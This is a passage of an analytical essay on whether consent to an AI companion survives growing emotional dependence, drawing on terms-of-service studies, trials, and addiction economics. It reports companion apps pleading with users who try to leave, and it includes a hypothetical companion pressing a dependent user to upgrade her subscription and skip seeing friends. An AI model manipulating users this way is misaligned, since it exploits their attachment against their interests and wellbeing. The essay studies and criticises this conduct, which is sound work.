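# Does a user's initial consent to an AI relationship stay valid as dependence grows?

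## What does a person agree to when a relationship with an AI begins?

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies build systems for this purpose. Replika, one of the first, was created in 2017 and now has more than 42 million users. Other people use a general assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, as a companion. In both cases the relationship begins with a contract, which the user accepts by opening an account or starting to type. Some users later come to need the AI to keep their emotional balance. The question is whether the agreement they gave before they needed the AI still permits it and the company behind it to influence them.

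### Companions by design and companions by use

In *All too human?*, the philosopher Henry Shevlin reserves the term "Social AI" for conversational systems whose main purpose is to meet social needs such as companionship and romance. He adds a category of "indirect" social use, for people who turn to an AI tutor, an AI life coach or ChatGPT for company although its makers intended it for something else. Shevlin worries that rules written for companion apps may not cover these people. Their consent is also weaker than that of a Replika customer, who at least knows that she is signing up for an emotional product. Someone who opened ChatGPT for help with a spreadsheet and stayed to talk about her divorce never had to decide whether to begin a relationship.

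*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) cites counts of 16 active companion apps in 2022 and 337 in July 2025. It also cites a June 2025 international survey in which 70.5% of respondents had used AI for emotional support, a much broader category than having an AI companion.

Companies advertise the relationship as one that develops. Luka, the firm behind Replika, describes an AI friend that remembers what matters to the user and "reaches out over time", and adds that it should complement human relationships, not replace them. According to the App Store listing for Nomi, a rival app, each conversation adds to a "growing bond" that leaves the user feeling "truly valued and loved". Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, describes an optional setting that keeps a Nomi active while the user is away and then has it message her about what it "did".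 So a new user gets some notice from the advertising that attachment is the intended result.

### What the contract covers

The contract a person accepts is mostly about matters other than the relationship. Using the service counts as agreement under both OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which govern its assistant Claude. An OpenAI user accepts the system's output at her "sole risk" and agrees not to treat it as her only source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. Where the law allows, OpenAI caps its liability at the greater of $100 and what she paid for the service in the previous twelve months. She may stop using the service at any time.

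These warnings are about errors ChatGPT may make, such as giving a wrong date or bad legal advice. A user who reads every line of the main document will find no clause about becoming attached to the system, being persuaded by it, or how the company may treat her if she comes to depend on it.

Other providers have similar terms. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the terms of six general assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and DeepSeek) as presented to consumers in the European Union in November 2025. Two annotators checked each service against a list of 59 questions. None of the six providers clearly described what its service does or promised anything about its quality. All six offered 30 days' notice of changes to the terms but reserved the right to change the service itself without notice.

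That last right is the important one for consent to influence, because the model comforts or persuades the user, and the company can replace it overnight without changing the contract. Shevlin recounts that when Replika made such a change in January 2023, suspending erotic role-play, many users were devastated, and one described losing a "best friend".

Rauh and colleagues examined the terms of five of the most popular companion apps (Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky). All five implied that users alone are responsible for the system's outputs and for their own safety, and four of the companies could change their terms immediately and without notice.

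Rauh and colleagues also recorded scripted sessions in each app, in which they told the character that they were about to unsubscribe and delete it. Nomi's reply included "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Replika and Linky generated questions about why the user wanted to leave. These were single messages to new accounts, and the researchers do not present them as a systematic test of the models. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examines whether companion apps time emotional appeals to the moment when a user tries to leave, and whether those appeals keep people engaged. The terms make a user responsible for outputs, which is different from asking whether she agrees to receive such pleas.

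In *The Governance of Intimacy*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the terms and privacy policies of six romantic AI platforms, three Western and three Chinese. They identified a "temporal mismatch" in which platforms obtain consent at registration, long before any attachment forms, and attachment then leads people to disclose far more than they did at first. Several platforms treat continued use as consent to new terms. Grok's maker, which offers a romantic character called Ani, owes most Grok users no notice of changes beyond a new date at the top of the document. Only three of the six platforms gave users any way to refuse the use of their conversations for training, and nobody can meaningfully withdraw a disclosure once a model has been trained on it.

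Zhan and colleagues write about personal data, and they acknowledge that broad licences and disclaimers also appear in ordinary digital services. But the mismatch applies to influence in much the same way, since a user's susceptibility to a companion's requests also develops after registration. *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (2026) reports, from users' online threads, that people worry more about who stores and reuses their chats once they have come to see those chats as intimate. This suggests that users' view of the bargain can change even if the clause they accepted stays the same.

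All of this also assumes that users read the terms, but research that Pandit and colleagues review suggests that most people do not, because the documents are long and confusing.

### What consent does and what makes it valid

A surgeon who cuts into a patient wrongs her unless she has agreed to the operation. Consent is thus a power a person uses to release someone else from a duty owed to her, and so permit what would otherwise wrong her.

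Consent therefore matters only where an act would otherwise be wrong. A companion can recommend a film without anyone's permission. It more plausibly wrongs a user if it plays on her fear of losing it to sell her a subscription, or if it hides a commercial motive behind friendly advice. Shevlin worries about hidden commercial motives because a user who asks an AI "friend" what to buy may not know that a commercial interest has shaped the answer.

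A person who says yes gives valid consent only if she has the relevant information, is competent to decide, and acts voluntarily. A guest who accepts a slice of cake has not agreed to eat nuts if the host kept quiet about them. A man still groggy from an anaesthetic cannot validly agree to sell his house, because competence requires being able to understand the decision and weigh it. A tenant who lends her landlord her car because he threatens to evict her has not really permitted him to drive it.

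All three conditions come in degrees. People never know everything about what they agree to, they always decide under some pressure, and they may be competent to choose lunch but not to take out a mortgage. Disagreements therefore tend to be about how much information, competence or freedom is enough, and most people would ask for more as the stakes rise.

Valid consent also has a scope, which is the set of actions it permits. A neighbour who has your key to water the plants may not sleep in the spare room. The person who gave consent can usually withdraw it. A host may ask a dinner guest to leave before dessert, and if the guest stays after that, he is trespassing. But the right to withdraw protects people only if they can bear to use it. OpenAI's terms leave a user free to stop at any time, but they don't reduce what she loses or suffers by leaving.

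A contract can bind someone without fully meeting these conditions. Courts generally look to outward acts such as clicking a button, so a company may have an enforceable agreement with a user who had very little idea of what she was permitting. The contract does not settle whether her consent is morally valid, which is the question here unless the law is mentioned.

Mahari and Pataranutaporn (2024), two researchers at the MIT Media Lab, were early to ask whether people can "meaningfully consent to engaging in an AI relationship". In *We need to prepare for ‘addictive intelligence’*, an essay for *MIT Technology Review*, they gave two reasons for doubt. The first is that an AI draws on all of human culture to charm its user but has no wishes of its own, which makes it both "superior and submissive". They suggested that this allure may make consent "illusory". The second is that for many people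 the alternative to an AI relationship is "nothing at all".

Both reasons affect whether consent is voluntary, and both apply on the first day, before anyone has become dependent. Their account of addiction concerns what happens over time. They argued that a system that reflects back whatever affection the user looks for creates an echo chamber, and that repeated use may wear away her ability to deal with people who have desires of their own.

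Mahari and Pataranutaporn left their question open. They acknowledged the liberal objection to asking it, which they traced to the work of the psychologist Sherry Turkle: who is entitled to tell adults that they should not have what they like? They also proposed a rule that would let a companion become more charming or flirtatious if the user wished, as long as she showed no signs of isolation or addiction. The AI's permitted behavior would then depend on her current state as well as her wishes. They conceded that this would require assessing her mental state accurately without invading her privacy.

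### Habit, reliance, dependence and addiction

Attachment and addiction threaten consent in different ways, so it helps to distinguish them, though people often use the words interchangeably. Shevlin describes an interview study in which four of fourteen Replika users felt deeply attached "or even addicted" to it, as if addiction were just stronger attachment.

How a user responds when the service goes down for an evening depends on whether she is habituated to the AI, reliant on it, or emotionally dependent on it. Habituation means that repeated use has become automatic, so that a person stops noticing or reconsidering it. A user who is merely habituated reaches for her phone at ten o'clock, finds that the app is not working, and reads a book. Reliance means counting on the AI for some task, such as rehearsing a difficult phone call. A reliant user makes the call badly or rehearses with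 her sister. Emotional dependence, or "dependence" for short, means needing the AI to keep one's emotional balance. A dependent user cannot settle until the service returns.

The outage reveals less about addiction, which involves impaired control. An addicted person keeps using something even though it harms what she cares about, typically with cravings and after failed attempts to cut down. Better evidence of addiction is whether she goes back to the service once it is restored, despite having resolved to stay away.

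Habituation, reliance, dependence and addiction can each occur without the others. Many people depend emotionally on a husband or a sister without being addicted to them, and most habits do no harm. Each state also affects consent differently. Habituation makes it harder to tell whether someone who continues the relationship is choosing to. Reliance makes leaving inconvenient. Dependence makes leaving painful, which may make staying less voluntary, and addiction raises doubt about whether a person who has decided to stop can do so.

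### Ruth at month one and month eight

Ruth, an invented user, is an adult who finds small talk difficult. She signs up for an AI companion to practise conversation for 20 minutes a day, and accepts the terms without reading them closely. Eight months later she talks to the AI for three hours a day and panics when there is an outage. One week it urges her to upgrade to a more expensive subscription and to skip a visit to friends. She has known all along that she is talking to a machine, and she has never told it to stop.

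By the definitions above, Ruth is emotionally dependent. We can't tell whether she is also addicted, because the story doesn't include any attempt to cut down. The sales pitch is fairly similar to what Rauh and colleagues recorded in Replika. The app's subscription screens show the user's own companion in the background, and the companion responds warmly when the user buys things for it. The advice about the friends is an assumption of the story.

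Ruth did agree to something. There are four ways in which that permission could fail to reach month eight.

If Ruth could not foresee the dependence, her consent was poorly informed from the first day, even though nothing went wrong until later. If the company's advertising promised a growing bond, as Nomi's does, the company could point to that promise. Ruth could reply that expecting to grow fond of a chatbot is very different from expecting to panic without it.

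The AI's later conduct may fall outside what a user agreed to, even if she had foreseen all of it. Someone who signs up for conversation practice has presumably agreed to let the AI correct and encourage her, but keeping her away from her friends seems closer to the opposite of what she came for. The company will say, however, that she accepted general terms for a general service, and that her private reasons for joining were never part of the agreement.

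Ruth may no longer be able to refuse freely. Her contract lets her close her account whenever she likes, but doing so would bring on the panic she already feels during an outage. If she can't bear that panic, her staying tells us little about what she agrees to. Asking her again would not obviously help, because her answer would come under the same pressure.

The relationship may also have changed what Ruth wants. Suppose somebody asks her in month eight whether she still consents, when she has all the facts and could leave without much distress. She says that she prefers the AI to her friends and is glad of its advice. When she signed up, she wanted to get better at talking to people, and this answer would have appalled her. Her approval is sincere, but eight months with the AI helped produce it, and it is not obvious whether her consent should depend on her original wishes or her present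 ones.

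## How does dependence on an AI develop, and how common is it?

Ruth took eight months to go from 20 minutes a day to three hours. Most experiments on AI companionship have lasted only three to five weeks, with paid volunteers who talked to an AI for five or ten minutes at a time. They can therefore detect early signs of dependence, but not the state Ruth was in by month eight.

The most informative studies are randomised trials, in which researchers randomly assign people to different systems. If a survey finds that heavy chatbot users are lonely, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or they may have turned to it because they already were. In a trial, random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a clear difference at the end is probably due to the AI.

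### Two trials of daily use

In a 2025 trial run with OpenAI, 981 people agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) summarises the results. Across all groups, loneliness and time spent with others both fell slightly. Participants who talked to ChatGPT for longer were lonelier at the end, socialised less, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use. All these effects were very small, with regression coefficients of 0.06 at most.

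The finding about longer use is a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial. The researchers randomly assigned the topic and the voice, but participants chose how long to talk, and those who were already lonely may well have talked for longer. The randomised comparison of topics found no clear evidence that personal conversations make people more dependent than impersonal ones. The fall in loneliness is also uncertain, because no group went without ChatGPT for comparison. Ruth's three hours a day is over thirty times the average participant's use, which was little more than five minutes a day.

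In their own controlled trial, Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (a scale of belonging and satisfaction with one's relationships), or how they thought the daily task had affected their friendships. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game group after one and two weeks, but this difference had disappeared by day 21.

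When asked four weeks after the trial ended, 14 of 65 people in the Replika group (22%) said they had continued using it after the trial, compared with 40 of 65 in the word-game group (62%) who had continued playing. Only six said they were still using Replika.

This is decent evidence that most people do not form a habit of using a companion app within three weeks, but it is weaker evidence about dependence. Many people play Wordle every morning out of habit, and few would lose their emotional balance without it. The participants also had not sought out a companion, and the researchers asked them not to tell Replika anything sensitive, which probably made attachment less likely.

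In a third trial, which Guingrich and Graziano review, 89 people spent five weeks using a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Copilot for social and emotional conversation, while 60 others used AI and the internet as they normally would. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish "liking", the pleasure of an experience, from "wanting", the drive to have it again, because the drive can persist after most of the pleasure has gone. For example, a smoker may still crave cigarettes but no longer enjoy them.

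In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether something similar happens with AI. As a language model writes, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a "steering vector", another such list, which changes how the model replies when added to those numbers. Adding it produces more jokes, more claims of feelings and experiences, and more signs of interest in the user, while subtracting it makes replies cold and formal. The researchers added or subtracted different amounts of the vector to make five versions of one model, Llama 3.1 70B.

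The researchers then recruited 2,028 UK adults, matched to the census by age, gender and race, and assigned each to one version. Participants had a short conversation with it every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal matters, and half debated UK policy. About nine in ten stayed to the end.

After each conversation, participants rated how engaging and likeable the AI was on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was only 4 points. About half of the narrowing came from lower ratings for the relationship-seeking versions, and the rest came from higher ratings for the relationship-avoiding ones.

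Wanting, by contrast, increased. Once a week, participants rated their agreement with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Averaged over the month, those with a relationship-seeking version scored 6 points higher than those with a relationship-avoiding one. Scores rose by about 2 points a week across all the versions, and somewhat faster with the friendlier ones. Over the same weeks, participants' sense that the AI understood them declined. Kirk and colleagues contrast this with a healthy human relationship, where the early excitement also fades but the attachment deepens because the relationship brings real benefits.

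The evidence for growth over time is weaker than the evidence for a difference between the versions. Most of the increase came in the final week, when the conversations were ending for good, and people are sadder about a last conversation than about a weekend's break. A single question about sadness is also a rough measure of wanting.

Participants' expectations about their future behavior are better evidence. Those who had spent the month with a relationship-seeking AI rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future than those who had used a relationship-avoiding one, after adjusting for their initial answers. In a parallel study of 1,506 people who had only one session with the AI, the relationship-seeking versions had no such effect a month later. So how relationship-seeking a company makes its AI can affect how much people want AI companionship later, at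 least if they use it repeatedly.

Kirk and colleagues also let participants choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI at the end, and 44% did. Participants in this study were twice as likely to do so as those in the single-session study, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies. Averaged over the month-long study, people with friendly versions of the AI were no more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones.

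Kirk and colleagues then sorted participants by whether each person's liking and wanting had risen or fallen. For 23% of them, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a signal that dependency is forming. Because the sorting uses the direction of change, this group can include someone who ended the month only slightly sad, so the 23% is not a rate of dependence.

The AI's friendliness also doesn't explain most of these cases. For every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one extra person showed the pattern, a difference of about four percentage points. The pattern must therefore have been nearly as common among people who had the relationship-avoiding AI. When people had a relationship-seeking AI and emotional conversations, which is closer to how people use companions, there was one extra case for every 11 people.

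Liking and wanting both peaked at a friendliness setting halfway between the unmodified model and the friendliest version, then declined. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. They also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that models became more relationship-seeking each year. The typical 2025 model was more than halfway from the unmodified setting to the peak.

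### The order in which attachment forms

In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed a sequence and tested it on 303 American users of the companion apps Replika and Character.ai. In their sequence, a user first sees the AI as something that can think, remember and plan, then begins to feel towards it as she would towards a friend. Psychologists call this a parasocial bond because it is one-sided. The bond leads her to put more into the conversations and disclose more, and she then becomes attached and dependent.

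The evidence for this order is indirect, because participants answered all the questions in one survey and the researchers never observed one step coming before another. To test the order, the researchers swapped the two middle steps, and about half of the statistical paths stopped being significant. This gives the proposed order some support, but some of the causation could still run the other way. For example, people who already depend on an AI may be more inclined to believe it has a mind.

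Hwang and colleagues then asked 110 of these users to chat once a week for four weeks with a plain chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and given a short instruction to act as a companion. The users' ratings of it dropped in the second week and then recovered. By the third week, their attachment to it no longer differed significantly from their attachment to their own companions.

But the distress they expected to feel if someone took the new chatbot away stayed clearly lower, by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, and the gap showed no sign of closing. Distress at the AI's absence separates emotional dependence from fondness, so dependence may take longer to form than attachment does. However, these people already had an AI companion, and their feelings about it strongly predicted their feelings about the new chatbot. Someone like Ruth, who has no such history, might become attached more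 slowly. Guingrich and Graziano describe a 12-week study of 28 new Replika users in which relationships formed gradually, as they do between people.

Teenagers' accounts suggest a similar path. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by people aged 13 to 17. The posts describe comfort from AI companions, but also attachment and dependence that disrupted school and friendships. The writers felt guilt or grief even though they knew the AI was artificial, just as Ruth panics despite knowing this.

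### What dependence scales measure

Researchers usually measure dependence with questionnaires, often adapted from older ones about addiction. Hwang and colleagues adapted a Facebook addiction scale to ask how much the AI occupies a person's thoughts, whether she feels an urge to use it more and more, and whether she would become restless if she could not use it. Other scales ask whether people become "fully absorbed" in a chatbot or rely on it too much. Such questionnaires can fail to distinguish between habituation, reliance and emotional dependence. There is also a separate dispute over whether dependence on an AI is ever an addiction.

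*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani et al., 2026) compared several of these scales with people's descriptions of themselves. Of the 290 Americans surveyed, all aged 18 to 25 and using general-purpose chatbots at least once a week, 74 agreed that they were dependent on AI. Yet on average these 74 disagreed with the items on the dependence scales. Their median response to "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" was the lowest option, the same as for the other participants.

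People who called themselves dependent tended to score higher on the scales, with correlations of around 0.4 to 0.5 on the items that best separated them from the rest. But a researcher who relied on the usual questionnaires would have concluded that hardly any of the 74 had a problem.

Most likely, they meant something else by the word. They described using AI many times a day for almost everything, saving time with it, and handing over schoolwork and decisions. Only five of the 74 reported using it for reasons related to companionship. By the earlier definitions, most of them were habituated to AI or reliant on it. A few seem to have gone further, including one who felt a need to talk to a chatbot to feel better when anxious.

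Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales fail to capture dependence as users experience it. Their results are at least as strong evidence that asking people whether they are "dependent" is a poor way to find those who cannot cope without an AI.

In the survey, users who described themselves as dependent turned to chatbots more often than the others, and their use had grown more, but their sessions were not significantly longer. Frequent and growing use may therefore be better warning signs than long sessions. For example, someone who checks in with an AI for two minutes 30 times a day may be more dependent than someone who talks to it for an hour on Sundays.

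### How many people are dependent

There is no reliable figure for how many adults depend emotionally on an AI, but surveys have measured how many use one for company or support. Before their trial began, Kirk and colleagues asked their UK sample about the previous year, and 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. Only 8% had done so weekly, and 4% daily. The overall figure was 70.5% in the international survey that Rauh and colleagues cite, which shows how much the results depend on the question and on who answers it.

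If emotional dependence usually involves near-daily use, the 4% is a rough upper limit on how common it was in Britain in the spring of 2025. The figure could be too high because the participants came from an online research panel, whose members may use AI more than other people do, or too low if some participants didn't think of their long chats with ChatGPT as companionship.

OpenAI has published a much lower figure for its own users. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15% of those active in a given week, then more than a million people, showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI looked in users' messages for signs of an exclusive attachment that came at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

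So the figure leaves out anyone who would panic without ChatGPT but didn't reveal it in a message that week. It probably includes some people who sounded more attached than they were, and OpenAI warned that because these conversations are so rare, small changes in measurement can change the result a lot. Most people use ChatGPT for reasons other than a relationship, so the rate is presumably higher among users of Replika, many of whom come for one.

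The published figures range from 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users to the quarter of Milton and colleagues' sample who called themselves dependent, mostly because researchers count different things. The lowest figure covers only users who showed visible signs of attachment in a single week, while the highest includes people who rely on a chatbot for homework. Neither is a good estimate of how many people are in Ruth's position.

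Online forums show what the more serious cases look like. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) studied posts from two Reddit communities about the harms of AI, one of them devoted to chatbot addiction. About 15% of posts were mainly about addiction and dependency, and another 13% were about relapse, recovery and support. These shares don't show how common dependence is among users in general, since people join a forum on chatbot addiction because they are worried. But the posts about relapse suggest that some people stopped and then went back, a pattern that a month-long trial with paid daily conversations is badly suited to detect.

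### Loneliness and other effects on wellbeing

Many people turn to an AI to feel better, and in the short run it does seem to help. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people were in a slightly better mood (2.5 points out of 100) after talking with a relationship-seeking AI than after talking with a relationship-avoiding one. This advantage shrank over the month.

After four weeks, Kirk and colleagues found no difference between users of the friendly and cold versions in emotional health (wellbeing, anxiety and depression) or social health (loneliness and connection to others). The sample was large enough to rule out all but small average effects in either direction. Together with the Replika trial, this suggests that talking briefly to a friendly AI every day for a few weeks neither relieves loneliness much nor causes it in most people. The slight fall in loneliness in the OpenAI trial does not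 overturn this conclusion, because that trial had no comparison group.

After a month, participants who discussed their feelings with the AI had worse emotional health than those who debated policy with it, but the difference was very small (0.06 of a standard deviation). Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with people who had only one session. Those who discussed their feelings were no worse off than the single-session group, while those who debated policy were a little better off. This second comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that discussing feelings with the AI did no harm and was less helpful than debating policy.

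The example also shows how much the choice of comparison matters. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, the Substack writer benmtappin argues that the same chatbot can look helpful or harmful depending on what we assume people would have done without it. To learn its effect on individuals and society, he argues, we should compare it with what they would actually have done. Guingrich and Graziano compared Replika with word games, and Kirk and colleagues mainly compared a warm AI with a cold one. Neither comparison matches the life of someone who has nobody to talk to and might otherwise spend the evening in silence. Ruth, however, misses an evening with friends when she follows the AI's advice and stays at home.

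An average effect near zero can also hide benefits to some people and harm to others. Guingrich and Graziano checked for this by comparing the 31 Replika users who scored worst on measures such as loneliness, self-esteem and mental health with the other 47. The lower-scoring group did not report larger effects on their social lives, either positive or negative. But with groups this small, the trial could easily have missed a serious effect on a few people, and ten minutes a day for three weeks may be too little use to produce one.

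## Can people foresee at the start how dependent they will become?

If Ruth could foresee her dependence when she signed up, the company can say that she accepted it, much as someone who takes out a mortgage accepts 25 years of payments. If she couldn't, her consent was poorly informed. Economists have argued for decades about how well people foresee their own habits, using smoking as their main example.

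### Choosing a habit on purpose

The company's best argument comes from *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), by the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy. They argued that even people with strong addictions usually follow a consistent plan, weighing what they enjoy now against the harm it will do them later. They called a thing addictive for a person if using more of it now leads her to use more later. Their examples therefore include jogging, religion and "other people" as well as cigarettes and cocaine. This definition is much broader than one based on impaired control, and it fits emotional dependence on an AI fairly well.

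In their model, past use affects a person through a stock, S, which measures how much of a habit she has built up. Becker and Murphy wrote the equation for continuous time, but it is easier to follow in steps:

S next period = (1 − d) × S this period + use this period

Here d is the share of the stock that fades each period. In an addictive habit, a bigger stock makes the next hour of use more attractive. If the habit is harmful, a bigger stock also makes the same amount of use less satisfying, as when a drinker needs three glasses to feel what she once felt after one.

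A forward-looking person takes all this into account and spends an hour with an AI companion only if its value to her outweighs both the subscription fee and any later harm from strengthening the habit. If Ruth reasoned like this in month one, she knowingly accepted her situation in month eight, and it is hard to see what else anyone should have told her.

The argument also holds if Ruth is unhappy in month eight. Becker and Murphy accepted that people often become addicted because of misfortunes such as divorce or losing a job, but thought that taking the addictive thing away would make them even unhappier. An adult with nobody to talk to could reasonably decide that she would rather depend on an AI than stay lonely.

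Some evidence suggests that smokers do look ahead. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that, 11 years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking, news of the health risks had cut cigarette consumption per head by 34%. That would be odd if smokers ignored the distant future. In *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, Gruber and Köszegi studied cigarette tax increases that US states had passed but not yet put into effect, and they too concluded that smokers look ahead.

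But Becker and Murphy used a weak definition of rationality, which covers even a person who gives the future no weight. Such a person would behave the same way whether she knew she would become dependent and didn't care, or had never thought about it. She has accepted the dependence only in the first case. Their theory explains behavior, so it doesn't establish that people meet the information condition, which depends on what they know.

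The model also gives a reason to expect people to forecast their dependence badly. For strongly addictive things, Becker and Murphy found a tipping point in the stock of past use. Use falls to zero if the stock is below that point, but climbs to a high level and stays there if the stock is above it. A temporary period of stress can push someone past the tipping point, and she may stay addicted after the stress ends. So two people who start using an AI in almost the same way could end up with very different levels of dependence. To predict her own, a new user would need to know how close she is to the tipping point and whether she will go through a stressful event such as a divorce.

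### Projection bias

People also make a more systematic mistake. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), argued that people usually know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. Someone who shops for food when hungry buys too much, because she half assumes that she will stay hungry. They expressed this "projection bias" as a weighted average:

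predicted value = (1 − a) × value in the future state + a × value in today's state

If a is 0, the person predicts her future tastes correctly. If a is 1, she expects to feel exactly as she does today.

They describe an experiment that gives a sense of the size of a. Office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Among those who were hungry when they chose and expected to be hungry when they ate, 78% picked an unhealthy snack. Among those who had just eaten and expected to be full the following week, 26% did. Among those who had just eaten but expected to be hungry, 56% did. This last group allowed for a bit more than half of the change in their appetite, so a is roughly 0.4 if we treat these percentages as a measure of desire.

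Another experiment is closer to the problem of leaving an AI. Researchers showed people a coffee mug and asked how much money they would want in exchange for it if they owned it. When the researchers later gave them the mug, they wanted significantly more. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that people who buy something can overestimate how easily they could give it up. A contract that lets a user stop at any time may lead to the same mistake.

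An example with invented numbers combines the equations for the stock and for projection bias. Suppose that Ruth's use of the AI adds 1 unit to the stock every week, and that a tenth of the stock fades each week (d = 0.1). The stock is 1 after the first week and 1.9 after the second. It keeps rising, ever more slowly, towards 10, where each week's fading cancels each week's use. Suppose also that her exit cost, meaning what she would lose or suffer by leaving, equals the stock. Her exit cost is then 0 on the first day and 10 once the habit has fully formed.

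If a is 0.5, Ruth's forecast on the first day is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, which is half the true cost. The forecast improves as the weeks pass:

| Week | Cost of leaving now | Her forecast of the eventual cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 9.4 |
| 35 | 9.7 | 9.9 |

Ruth learns how hard it will eventually be to leave only as leaving gets harder. Suppose she would never have signed up for anything if she had expected the difficulty of leaving to rise above 8. On the first day she predicts that it will reach 5, so she signs up. By week ten she predicts 8.3 and realises that she should not have started, but the difficulty has already reached 6.5.

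The example credits Ruth with too much foresight, because it assumes she knows how much she will use the AI. Her use rose ninefold, and at that level the stock would approach 90. Loewenstein and colleagues consider this mistake about future desire especially harmful, because it leads people to take up something addictive for a short while, intending to stop, and then find that they want it more than they expected.

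Projection bias can also make a newcomer underestimate how much she will enjoy something, which Loewenstein and colleagues suggest is partly why companies offer free trials. So Ruth may have done well out of the bargain, but the bias suggests that she didn't know what she was agreeing to, and this matters for consent either way.

Once a person is dependent, the same bias can make leaving look worse than it is. If Ruth stopped using the AI altogether, her stock would halve in about seven weeks, but while she still needs the AI, she will tend to imagine always needing it almost as much. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study of people addicted to heroin who attended a clinic for doses of a substitute drug. The researchers asked them to choose between extra money and an extra dose at a visit five days later. Those who chose just before receiving their dose that day valued the future dose almost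 twice as much as those who chose just after.

### What smokers and phone users expected

Forecasts by young smokers are the clearest evidence that people misjudge a habit near its beginning. Loewenstein and colleagues report that among American high school students who smoked less than one cigarette a day, only 15% thought they might be smoking in five years. Five years later, 42% were still smoking, and 28% smoked every day. Students who already smoked more than a pack a day predicted more accurately. Of these, 68% expected to be smoking in five years, and 80% were still smoking at least half a pack a day five years later.

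The economists Gruber and Zinman give a similar figure for high school seniors who smoked. Although 56% said they would not be smoking five years later, only 31% had quit by then.

The lightest smokers made the biggest mistake, as projection bias would predict, since they were furthest from the state they had to imagine. Loewenstein and colleagues add that overconfidence about willpower may explain some of the error, because the heavy smokers were too optimistic as well. Gruber and Köszegi also accept that smokers, though forward-looking, fail to recognise how difficult quitting will be. Which explanation is right makes little difference to the validity of consent, because in both cases the newcomer has a false idea of what she is starting.

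However, cigarettes are probably a misleading guide to the scale of the problem, because nicotine is a drug, these smokers were teenagers, and few participants in Guingrich and Graziano's trial were still using Replika a month later.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment in *Digital Addiction* (2021) is closer to Ruth's case because it involved adults and software. In 2020, they recruited American smartphone users and recorded their use of web browsers, YouTube and four social media apps, including Facebook and Instagram. At the start, the 1,933 people in the final sample spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these.

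The researchers told a randomly chosen quarter of participants that in three weeks they would start earning $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. During the three weeks of payments, this group used the apps for 56 fewer minutes a day than the others, a fall of 39%. Using the apps less had weakened the habit, so after the payments stopped, the group still used them for 19 fewer minutes a day over the next three weeks and 12 fewer over the three weeks after that.

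Participants predicted this effect well, but they hardly acted on their knowledge that the apps were habit-forming. Someone who takes a habit into account should start cutting down before the payments begin, because a weaker habit would make the money easier to earn. In the three weeks between the announcement and the first payments, participants cut their use by only about five minutes a day, which was 12% of what the researchers' model predicts for people who fully account for the habit.

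Allcott and colleagues also let a random group set their own daily time limits on app use. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day (16%). In the final weeks, 78% of the group still had limits that would have restricted their earlier use, although nobody paid them to. This suggests that many people had been using the apps more than they wanted to. Using both treatments in their model, the researchers estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use.

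In *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, the three economists show that the effect varied widely around that average. Self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Even a user who knew the average would therefore have little idea how much she would be affected.

Participants without payments or limits underestimated their future use by only six minutes a day, or about 4%, which seems to favour the company. But they already used these apps heavily, and the researchers reminded them of their recent use just before asking for a forecast. A person opening her first account has no recent use to go by. The experiment shows that experienced users can predict their own screen time. Screen time is also much easier to predict than how upset they would be if an app disappeared.

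The gap between what people knew and how they acted is a more serious problem for the view that Ruth's consent was uninformed. Suppose she knew that AI companions can be habit-forming but gave it no thought. A borrower who knows that her interest rate may rise can't cancel the loan by saying she never thought about it. Consent is harder to challenge when someone ignored a known risk than when she couldn't have known about it.

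### Choosing and drifting

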